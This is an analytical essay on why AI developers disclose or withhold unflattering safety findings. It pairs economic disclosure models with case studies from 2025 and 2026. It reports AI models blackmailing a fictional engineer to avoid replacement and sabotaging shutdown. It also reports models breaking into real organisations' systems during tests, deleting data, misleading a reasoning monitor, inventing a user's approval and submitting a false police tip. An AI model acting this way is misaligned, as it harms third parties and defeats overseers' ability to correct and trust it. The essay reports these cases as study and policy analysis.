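Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a man selling closed boxes of apples. Each box can hold 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. He may not lie, but he may say nothing or something vague. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number. The argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with his customers again, the case in which Grossman thought a seller has the most reason to mislead.

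Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or withhold each one. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism," so the salesman reports everything.

These results depend on conditions that system cards often don't meet. One is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman wrote that a doctor can state where he trained, but nobody can easily verify a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that it "checks for" a problem is closer to the second kind of claim.

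Buyers also need to know what to ask. Grossman thought disclosure laws might help where a consumer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Before May 2025, few people reading a system card would have wondered whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, so they could infer nothing from a developer's silence about it. They knew to ask once Anthropic published its result, which may be the best argument for the company's "race to the top".

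Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. He acknowledged that this was extreme, since the buyer would in effect have to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI developer can verify such a statement from the developer. In another version of his model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact he mentioned. Someone who reads only the summary of a 200-page system card would be wise to make a similar assumption about what the summary omits.

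### What a penalty does

A small example shows how a penalty for candor changes the outcome. Suppose a developer tests a model and makes a finding with a severity of 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, where 0 means the model behaved well. The developer can publish the finding or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Its loss equals the severity that readers believe the finding has.

If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average severity, 50. A developer with a finding of 0 would rather publish it and lose nothing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones must have findings of 50 or 100, so readers assume 75. A developer with a finding of 50 now prefers to publish too, because it loses 50 instead of 75. Only developers with findings of 100 are left, so readers assume 100 of any silent developer, and these developers lose 100 whether they publish or not.

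Now suppose that a developer also incurs a penalty, *c*, if it publishes any finding above 0. A developer with a finding of 0 still publishes it. A developer with a finding of 100 would lose 100 + *c* by publishing and at most 100 by staying silent, so any penalty is enough to keep it silent.

Whether the developer with a finding of 50 publishes it can depend on what readers expect. Suppose the penalty is 40, so the total harm to the developer from publishing is 90. If readers expect developers to publish findings of 50, they treat silence as a finding of 100, and the developer is better off publishing. If they expect developers to hide such findings, they treat silence as a finding of 75, and the developer is better off hiding it. In both cases the developer does what readers expect. This happens whenever the penalty is between 25 and 50. Whatever readers expect, the developer publishes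 if the penalty is below 25 and stays silent if it is above 50.

Two industries with the same penalty could therefore end up with very different habits, and an industry used to silence might stay silent. Companies also have a reason to prefer silence. With a penalty of 40, a developer with a finding of 50 loses 90 if openness is normal and 75 if silence is. A developer with a finding of 100 loses 100 if openness is normal and 75 if silence is, while a developer with a finding of 0 loses nothing in either case. Smith proves a more general version of this result in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. If more than one outcome can sustain itself, no company is worse off in the one with less disclosure, and some are better off. Developers are therefore unlikely to agree on more openness for their own benefit. Pressure for it has to come from people who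 want the information, or from developers that care about more than this kind of loss.

The standard version of this argument is Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which every disclosure has the same fixed cost, such as the expense of verification or the help it gives competitors. Suppose, using Smith's version, that companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that disclosure costs 10. Every company worth less than 20 then stays silent, because investors value silent companies at their average of 10, and a company worth 20 would also have 10 left after paying to disclose. With evenly spread values, the cutoff for staying silent is twice the cost, so no company discloses once the cost reaches 50.

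Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that the cost of disclosure does not depend on how good or bad the news is. A penalty for candor surely does depend on it, since headlines about blackmail hurt more than headlines about a slightly higher error rate. If the penalty rises with severity, developers have the least reason to publish their most serious findings, which are the ones outsiders most need. The quality of the evidence also matters. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more harm. A developer might therefore find it easier to withhold an ambiguous result from a contrived scenario than a clear count of real incidents.

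### Doubt about who has tested

Concealing bad news can be worthwhile even when candor carries no penalty. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Smith sets out one explanation, which is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers with no news cannot prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

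Suppose that in the example the penalty is zero and half of all developers never run the test. Their models have the same average severity as everyone else's, which is 50. Out of every six developers, three have not tested, and the other three have findings of 0, 50 and 100. The developers with findings of 0 and 50 publish them. If the other four stay silent, readers will assume that each has the group's average severity, which is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) ÷ 4, or 62.5. The developer with the worst finding loses 62.5 by staying silent and would lose 100 by publishing, so it stays silent.

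The developer saves 37.5 this way, but part of the loss shifts to developers that never tested, because readers now think their models are worse than they are. Even a little doubt about whether a developer tested is enough. If only one developer in ten skips the test, readers estimate 87.5 when a developer is silent, so a developer with a finding of 100 still benefits from hiding it.

Smith suggests that costs better explain silence when managers clearly have the information, and that doubt matters more in cases like drug trials, where investors don't know when results will arrive. AI developers probably face both situations. Outsiders can assume that a developer knows how well its model writes code, but not that it has tested the model for blackmail. They therefore had little basis for assuming the worst when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

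### Readers who trust silence too much

Unraveling also requires readers to reason like Grossman's apple buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a two-player laboratory game. The sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

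If both players reasoned perfectly, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. But a receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average, and a sender with a 2 would do better by hiding it.

Senders in the experiment revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones because they believed, correctly on average, that they could get away with it. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read system cards seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer withheld. The user who left Anthropic because he "only" knew about its problems made the same mistake as those receivers, at least if his new provider had test results it had not shared.

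A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For AI, this could mean publishing a list of the tests for which each developer has reported no results. Directly asking the developers that haven't reported results, as Yudkowsky suggested, would have a similar effect.

Suppose that every developer in the example tests, but half of the readers are trusting, so they infer nothing from silence and assume a severity of 50. Even if the other half correctly assume 100, a developer that hides the worst finding loses 75 on average, rather than the 100 it would lose by disclosing it. It therefore hides the finding even when there is no penalty for candor.

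A smaller penalty is also enough to make a developer hide a finding of 50 when readers are trusting or when there is doubt about testing. The table gives the values of *c* at which the developer publishes or hides the finding.

| Situation | Always publishes | Depends on what readers expect | Always hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer tests, and all readers are skeptical | Below 25 | 25 to 50 | Above 50 |
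| Every developer tests, but half of readers learn nothing from silence | Below 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 | Above 25 |
| Half of developers never test, but all readers are skeptical | Below 10 | 10 to 12.5 | Above 12.5 |

A penalty of 20 would not stop this developer from publishing if every developer tested and all readers were skeptical, but it would be more than enough if half of developers never tested. Bad press may therefore be usually mild, as the optimists say, and still lead developers to say less, as the pessimists say.

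### Why a penalty also discourages testing

A penalty also affects whether developers test in the first place. Suppose half of developers never test. Without a penalty, a developer that tests loses 0, 50 or 62.5, depending on what it finds, for an average of 37.5. One that doesn't test loses 62.5, so testing saves 25. With a penalty of 20, developers hide findings of 50 as well, readers take silence to mean 60, and testing saves only 20. Developers would then no longer run a test that costs 22. The effect is modest because they can still hide whatever they find.

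The effect is much stronger if developers cannot be sure of keeping findings secret, because staff might leak them, a court might demand them or a law might require their publication. If every finding comes out, readers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they assume a severity of 50. A developer that tests loses 0, 50 + *c* or 100 + *c*, which averages 50 plus two-thirds of *c*. Without a penalty, testing makes no difference to its average loss. With a penalty of 30, testing raises its average loss by 20, so it is better off not testing.

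Sattizahn's allegation that Meta dropped questions whose answers were too "risky" to know fits this reasoning. But developers have other reasons to test, above all to find and fix faults before customers complain. A penalty for candor is therefore most likely to discourage tests that matter more to outsiders than to the product, such as a blackmail scenario that customers are unlikely to encounter.

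*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers may be more willing to host reviews by outside evaluators if the findings stay private. But the public then cannot judge how thorough the review was, and the developer faces no outside pressure to address serious concerns. A developer could announce that a review took place without publishing its findings. In the example, silence would then do the developer more harm, because readers would know it had something to report.

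### What the remedies would change

Each of the main proposals for protecting candor changes a different part of the example. If an outside group ran the same tests on every developer's models, readers would know that all of them had been tested. Even if developers still controlled the results, skeptical readers would take silence to mean 100 instead of 62.5. A developer would then gain nothing by hiding its worst finding unless disclosing it brought a penalty.

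An industry norm about what system cards should contain would change what readers expect. This could matter when the penalty is in the range where expectations decide the outcome, but that range is only 10 to 12.5 when half of developers never test. A norm to run certain tests would probably achieve more than a norm to publish whatever results a developer has.

A law can require developers to publish their findings, but if it doesn't also require them to look, a developer is better off not knowing. Grossman also worried that broad disclosure laws would lead sellers afraid of lawsuits to bury buyers in irrelevant detail.

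Safe harbors, rules that reduce the penalties for those who report a problem, would lower *c*. If everyone tests and readers are skeptical, cutting the penalty from 40 to 20 is enough to get developers to disclose findings of 50, whatever readers expect. But if half of developers never test, the worst findings stay hidden even when the penalty is zero. Legal protection would therefore work best together with common tests. It would also do little to stop customers who read a headline from switching to a competitor that discloses less.

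### What the example leaves out

The example probably exaggerates how much developers hide. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of this kind cannot explain how often they do. In these models, managers care only about the short-term share price. A real company may volunteer bad news to earn a reputation for candor, or because it fears a lawsuit if it waits. A frontier developer releases several models a year to many of the same customers, so a reputation for honesty should be worth more to it than to Grossman's apple seller.

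Leaks and outside tests also make concealment riskier than the example suggests, and some employees care about honesty for its own sake or would quit over a cover-up. Competition could make the penalty for disclosure larger or smaller. Smith notes that studies of disclosure between competing companies reach very different results depending on their assumptions. If readers conclude from one developer's report that all such models share the fault, its competitors suffer too. The penalty is larger if readers blame only the developer that reported it, because its competitors then gain customers.

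The example also assumes that a finding's severity is fixed, but a developer can often reduce a problem before disclosing it. OpenAI published Sol's poor results once Astra had better ones, and Anthropic published Apollo's warning about an early version of Opus 4 after changing the model. The example predicts that both companies would hide such findings, but publishing them was probably less damaging by then.

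## Was Anthropic singled out over the Claude blackmail test?

Anthropic disclosed the blackmail without having fixed it, and the version of Claude Opus 4 that went on sale on May 22, 2025 still resorted to it. The result is probably the best-known unflattering finding an AI developer has published about its own product.

### The test and its conditions

Anthropic's testers invented a company and told Opus 4 to act as its assistant. They gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

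The famous 84% figure comes from one version of the test, in which the emails said that the new system shared Opus 4's values and was more capable. The model resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not publish that rate or the number of times it ran the test. The account takes up three paragraphs of a 120-page card.

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore designed a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The card's summary calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84% blackmail rate, because the difficulty was in building a situation that led to blackmail, and the rate was measured within that situation.

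Anthropic also disclosed that its earlier models chose blackmail in "a noticeable fraction" of runs. In a social media exchange about the card that Mowshowitz reprinted, Drake Thomas said nobody had looked for the behavior before this audit. He was more surprised that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was "already kinda like this" than by Opus 4's behavior. Customers had been using Sonnet 3.7 without any public alarm about blackmail. This allows a rare comparison of the same company with and without disclosure, and it suggests that the disclosure prompted the reaction more than the behavior did. The comparison is rough because Opus 4 chose blackmail more often, and Anthropic did not say how much more.

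The whistleblowing also occurred under specific test conditions. In the card's main example, Opus 4 worked for a simulated drug company, with instructions to act boldly and to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. It found that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators, though a simulated user had asked it only a simple, loosely related question. The model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica.

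Anthropic did publish figures for other models when it looked for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It ran an automated classifier on 414 audit transcripts and found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Sonnet 3.7 and 42 for the older Sonnet 3.5. The increase was modest, although Anthropic said Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

### What the headlines left out

Most headlines about the blackmail did not mention that it had happened in a test. Among them were Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* and Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025). The Decoder reported in its headline that Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also misidentified the target, who was a fictional engineer at a fictional company. The exceptions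 were Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*, which continued "in 84 percent of self-preservation tests", and IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*.

The table compares five of the articles. The opening here means the first paragraph and any summary above it.

| Outlet | Does the headline mention a test? | Does the opening mention a test? | Does the opening mention that the model was cornered? |
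|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | No | No |
| TechCrunch | No | No | No |
| Fortune | No | Yes | No |
| IBTimes UK | Yes | No | No |
| Notebookcheck | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporters often supplied the missing conditions further down in their articles. Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch opened by writing that the model "frequently tries to blackmail developers", but his second paragraph described the fictional company and the instruction to think about long-term consequences. He later linked the 84% figure to the right version of the test and explained that Anthropic had made blackmail the last resort. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about much of the reaction, called the article a good-faith attempt. Nolan's article was also careful, describing the test as "highly contrived" and reporting the model's preference for ethical means.

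Some of the errors were more serious than a missing condition. Axios wrote near the top of its article that Opus 4 "can conceal intentions". Anthropic reported in the card that the model nearly always described its extreme actions openly and did not try to hide them. Apollo had found much more deception, but in the early version, as Axios explained later in the article. Notebookcheck, the most careful of the five about the test itself, wrote that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail "far more than earlier versions". In the card, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4's rate was higher and gave no rates for earlier models.

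These articles named Anthropic because it had supplied the findings, which is different from treating it more harshly than its rivals. Fortune compared Anthropic favorably with Google and OpenAI, whose model cards had been late or missing. But someone who saw only the headlines would have learned that one company's AI blackmails people and nothing about other companies' models.

No published study appears to have counted news coverage of unflattering findings by developer, so the impression that Anthropic got more than its share rests on anecdotes. A useful count would have to start with the findings, because a company that publishes more of them will attract more stories even if journalists are fair. Researchers could collect every unflattering result about the leading models over a year, whether the developer or an outsider revealed it, and ask raters to score its seriousness without knowing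 which company was involved. They could then search a news database for stories from the following month and record whether each headline mentioned a test and whether the text mentioned rival models. If equally serious findings got more or harsher coverage when the developer published them itself, that would be evidence that developers face more scrutiny for findings they disclose.

Two findings from May 2025 would make a good first pair. Anthropic itself revealed the blackmail, and within days Palisade revealed that o3 had sabotaged its own shutdown. Mowshowitz thought the o3 result pointed to the bigger problem because nobody had cornered the model. But a story about an affair and a threat would probably attract more readers than one about a disabled computer script, whoever disclosed it, so a fair count would need many such pairs.

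### The backlash and Anthropic's replies

Many developers were angrier about the whistleblowing than the blackmail, perhaps because they could imagine it happening to them. VentureBeat, which called the whistleblowing behavior a "ratting" mode, collected their reactions. A co-founder of Nous Research, an open-source AI developer, asked why anyone would use such a tool when models commonly mistake harmless requests, such as a recipe for spicy mayonnaise, for dangerous ones. Ben Hyak, a co-founder of a startup that monitors AI systems, said he would never give the model access to his computer. Casper Hansen, who works on language processing, wrote that statements from Anthropic's safety staff made him "root a bit more" for OpenAI.

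VentureBeat at first described the behavior as a feature, then corrected the article to say that Anthropic had not designed it. Anthropic's wording may have encouraged this mistake by leaving reasonable doubt about how much the company disapproved. The card called such whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" before warning that it could go wrong when based on incomplete information.

Anthropic's reputation for caution also influenced how people read the finding. Austen Allred, a co-founder of a coding school, wrote one of the two most-viewed hostile posts, asking whether the company had lost its mind. When the developer Theo questioned him, Allred said he did not think the behavior was intended. He blamed an "over-the-top focus on safety" and expected that getting an OpenAI model to do the same would take a lot of work, which Theo soon disproved. The user who left for another service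 was similarly skeptical when someone told him the behavior wasn't a feature, and cited Anthropic's record of restricting its models. Some of this anger was therefore about a reputation Anthropic had before it published the card. A company known for permissive models might have faced less criticism for disclosing the same thing, so not all of the backlash should count as a penalty for candor.

Anthropic also had defenders, including Theo, a self-described "Anthropic hater" who wanted the company to lose. He thanked it for its transparency and demanded that Allred apologize. Allred later deleted his post.

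Anthropic's staff stood by the findings. Jan Leike, who led its safety work, told Axios that the final model was "in a really good spot" and that such behavior showed why safety testing was needed. A spokesperson referred VentureBeat to the model's system card. Sam Bowman, whose short post had caused much of the controversy, wrote that the whistleblowing was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage", because it appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

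Bowman's reassurance was a little too strong. His edited post had described the necessary prompting as "unusual but not super exotic", and the card reported similar, somewhat milder actions after subtler instructions. People chatting with Claude in an ordinary app had nothing to worry about, but those complaining to VentureBeat were mostly developers, who might well give a model email access and tell it to act on its own.

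One commentator who follows AI companies' safety reports remarked that Anthropic had presumably not expected so much attention. The blackmail passage's length supports this, since another reader who went to the card after seeing the headlines expected a thorough account and found only a few lines. Anthropic later published a fuller study, which included rivals' models. But if the alignment team meant the exercise to impress policymakers, the company can't have been hoping that nobody would notice. It may have wanted attention from officials and been surprised by how much it got from customers.

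### What Anthropic published afterward

If the reaction surprised Anthropic, its decision to publish in May 2025 is weak evidence of whether it would knowingly accept such a reaction. Its later system cards are a better test, because by then it knew what could happen.

Anthropic kept the original card online. The changelog in a later version lists a new footnote, formatting fixes and corrected figures for a test that gives the model impossible coding tasks, but no change to the blackmail passage.

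The cards then became much longer. Willison noted when the Opus 4 card came out that it was already nearly three times as long as the one for Sonnet 3.7. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages. The alignment assessment took up about thirty pages in May 2025. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first half of the assessment alone ran from page 53 to page 98, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary. In September, the whole assessment for Fable 5.1 took up nearly fifty pages. Fable 5.1 was only an update to an existing model, so the shorter assessment is not necessarily a retreat, and page counts are a crude measure of candor in any case.

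The kinds of findings also changed. The most notorious results of 2025 came from invented situations, whereas the 2026 cards contain more about what models did in real use and during accidents, such as Fable 5.1 inventing a user's approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the November card section by section. Its alignment topics include cheating during training, sandbox escapes, honesty, bias in the model's own favor, and a tendency to publish harmful content to public software registries. Few of these are as easy to picture as a model threatening to expose an engineer's affair. The simpler explanation for the change is that Anthropic's models now do far more work on real systems, so there is more real misbehavior to report, although the company might have come to prefer drier findings.

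Anthropic has also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low for Fable 5 to low for Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. (The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card at first gave Fable 5's rating as "low", and the company corrected it to match the body of the report.) The change is small and Anthropic is rating itself, but a company trying to avoid bad news could have left the rating alone.

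Anthropic also still features alignment prominently when it launches a model. Its June 2026 launch announcement included a paragraph and a chart on misaligned behavior, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section called "Safety and alignment". The June paragraph was favorable, though. In it, Anthropic reported that misaligned behavior was low and similar to an earlier model's, and it referred readers to the card, which is more than 300 pages long, for the rest, including the embarrassing details.

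The November card also has a gap, which cheema (2026) discussed in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, investigators found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The omission matters for any test like the blackmail scenario, since a model that recognizes the scenario as fictional may behave well only for that reason. It doesn't look much like concealment, because Anthropic published the awkward percentages and left out a measurement that is harder to make.

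The later cards are good evidence that the backlash did not silence Anthropic, although they can't rule out that it would have published more otherwise. A chilling effect was also less likely at Anthropic than at any other company. It had chosen to look for this behavior, and it markets itself as the safety-minded developer, so going quiet would have hurt it more than most developers.

None of this settles Goldman's worry about other companies. If one of them ran a similar test in the summer of 2025 and withheld the results, Anthropic's cards would not reveal it. Finding out would require the rivals' internal records, ideally from before and after May 2025, showing which tests they ran and who decided what to leave out.

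## Did the developers that disclosed first in 2026 fare worse?

By the end of July 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all knew that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. The public found out over the next seven weeks, one company at a time. This allows a rough comparison, usually lacking, between developers that disclosed a problem promptly and developers that had the same problem and waited. It is only rough because the incidents were not equally serious, and OpenAI had also disclosed a separate and much worse break-in at Hugging Face.

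### How one disclosure led to others

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began a November lawsuit over the incident, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It had little chance of keeping the attack secret, so the announcement is weak evidence of how candid it wanted to be.

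Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published an account on July 30. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open, and Claude attacked real systems while trying to finish its exercise. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks, so the incidents might never have become known if Anthropic had not searched for them.

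Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until this review. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, reports that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic's search therefore probably allowed Irregular to warn the others, and Anthropic only searched because of OpenAI's announcement. This is good evidence for the "race to the top" that Michael Gerstenhaber had hoped for, although this chain of events started with an attack that OpenAI could hardly have hidden.

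Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside service, and by then OpenAI's incidents in Irregular's tests were also public. Google was last, with Bloomberg reporting on September 18 that the company had confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The wait of about seven weeks doesn't prove that Google meant to hide anything, since Anthropic also needed until September to understand what its models had done.

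The table lists the developers in the order of their first disclosure.

| Developer | Disclosures in 2026 | Legal and official action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21: the Hugging Face break-in. By August: incidents in Irregular's tests | October: European requests for information. November 12: private lawsuit. November 16: California's lawsuit |
| Anthropic | July 30: three incidents in Irregular's tests. September 9: a fourth. October 9: unintended actions on outside websites | October: European requests for information. November 12: private lawsuit |
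| Meta | August: an incident in Irregular's tests | November 12: private lawsuit |
| Google | September 18: three break-ins in Irregular's tests | November 12: private lawsuit |

Of the three major actions in the table, OpenAI faced all three, Anthropic two, and the companies that disclosed later only one, though Google and Meta may have faced others not listed. The severity of the Hugging Face attack explains much of OpenAI's trouble. It is harder to say why Anthropic attracted more attention than Google.

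### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic published its July account a week after it began looking, and parts of the account were wrong. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The company thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It was also encouraged that its newest model, an internal research version, stopped its attack once it realized the target was real.

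Anthropic began to back away from its earlier position on August 31, when it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did not believe the incidents were "operational issues alone". On September 9 it withdrew the July claim, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on the open internet while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and made it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 was then more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown pieces of the evidence without the surrounding context,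 were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The research model's decision to stop its attack had seemed like good news, but it may have been luck. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic had written in July that, in another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

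In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The AI agents Anthropic used for its July search missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found those tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models that was preparing to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

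Anthropic attributed both the missed incident and the overconfident explanation partly to its desire to disclose quickly. That is believable, but haste alone doesn't explain why all of these errors made the company look better. Anthropic could have described the events in July and explained their causes after running the experiments. Waiting would have done little harm to the affected organizations, since Anthropic had contacted them, or was trying to, before it published.

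Anthropic was evidently no more guarded after six weeks of headlines about hacking. Its September report also included bad news it did not need to disclose to correct the record. Anthropic had rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic disclosed that a new system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that nothing was real misled the monitor too. It also conceded that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

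Google and Meta disclosed later, so they had more time to check their facts. A company can also avoid having to correct its disclosures by never investigating thoroughly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that a company is legally required to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that Anthropic's search showed "how expensive knowing is".

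### What the headlines said this time

Coverage of the July report was fairer than coverage of the blackmail test a year earlier. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), from the Associated Press, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* both mention testing in the headline, which Axios had not done in its blackmail headline.

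Reporters tended to treat Anthropic's incidents as a follow-up to OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) introduced Anthropic as the second major lab that month to disclose that its technology had hacked real targets. Good Morning America said Anthropic's models had "escaped", the same word it used for OpenAI's. Axios had to correct its story on this point because Anthropic's models had used a connection that was open all along, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. Disclosing nine days after OpenAI's more dramatic incident made the two easy to confuse, but it also made hacking by AI agents look like an industry-wide problem instead of one company's.

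Google received some criticism for its delay, and Constantin noted prominently that it "went last". But Constantin also argued that the breaches were largely one problem at one supplier, and that a model acting aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise called for. Anthropic had given roughly this explanation in July and withdrawn it ten days before Constantin's article appeared. Gemini may have reasoned more carefully than Claude. But Anthropic had published detailed evidence that its models were reckless, while someone who knew only that Gemini had "inadvertently" broken into three companies had no reason to think the same of Google's. This is an advantage of saying less, although a few articles can't show which company got the worst press overall.

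The Next Web gave Anthropic credit for its September report, calling it "unusually specific for a corporate disclosure". Journalists who read such a report closely can reward candor, even though the details also give them more to criticize.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic reported more misbehavior, which it considered less severe than the earlier incidents. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and got around limits on access to public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and withheld the agencies' names because some of those affected had asked it to. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits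 During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations.

The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, didn't mention the testing and made the report sound as if it described a deliberate attack. In one of the cases, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website in July to submit a false tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields empty. The tip ended up in spam, but Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

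The police complained about conduct and delay, with good reason. False leads can waste investigators' time, so a police department would want to know quickly that an AI had been sending them. Anthropic could have reported this case sooner with little loss of accuracy, because it could say the tip was false without working out what Haiku believed.

But the police could complain only because Anthropic had told them. The tip was anonymous and looked like spam, so they would probably never have traced it to Claude. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing late that it would probably have avoided by never disclosing the tip. Officials who want prompt reports have to criticize delay without encouraging companies to stay silent, which is difficult when nobody outside the company knows there is anything to report.

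According to IANS, the incidents also prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The directive doesn't single out the company that disclosed, since its competitors have to comply too. If Anthropic already had the safeguards in place, complying might even have been harder for its rivals.

### What California sued over

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued only OpenAI. His complaint is mostly about the company's conduct. State lawyers allege that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone (2026) reported for the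 Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He has a point about the general problem, since Irregular's tests produced break-ins at four companies. But the Hugging Face attack was much larger than any incident Anthropic reported, each of which involved a single copy of Claude working alone. Bonta was also interested in more than the break-in that OpenAI announced in July, which he called one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

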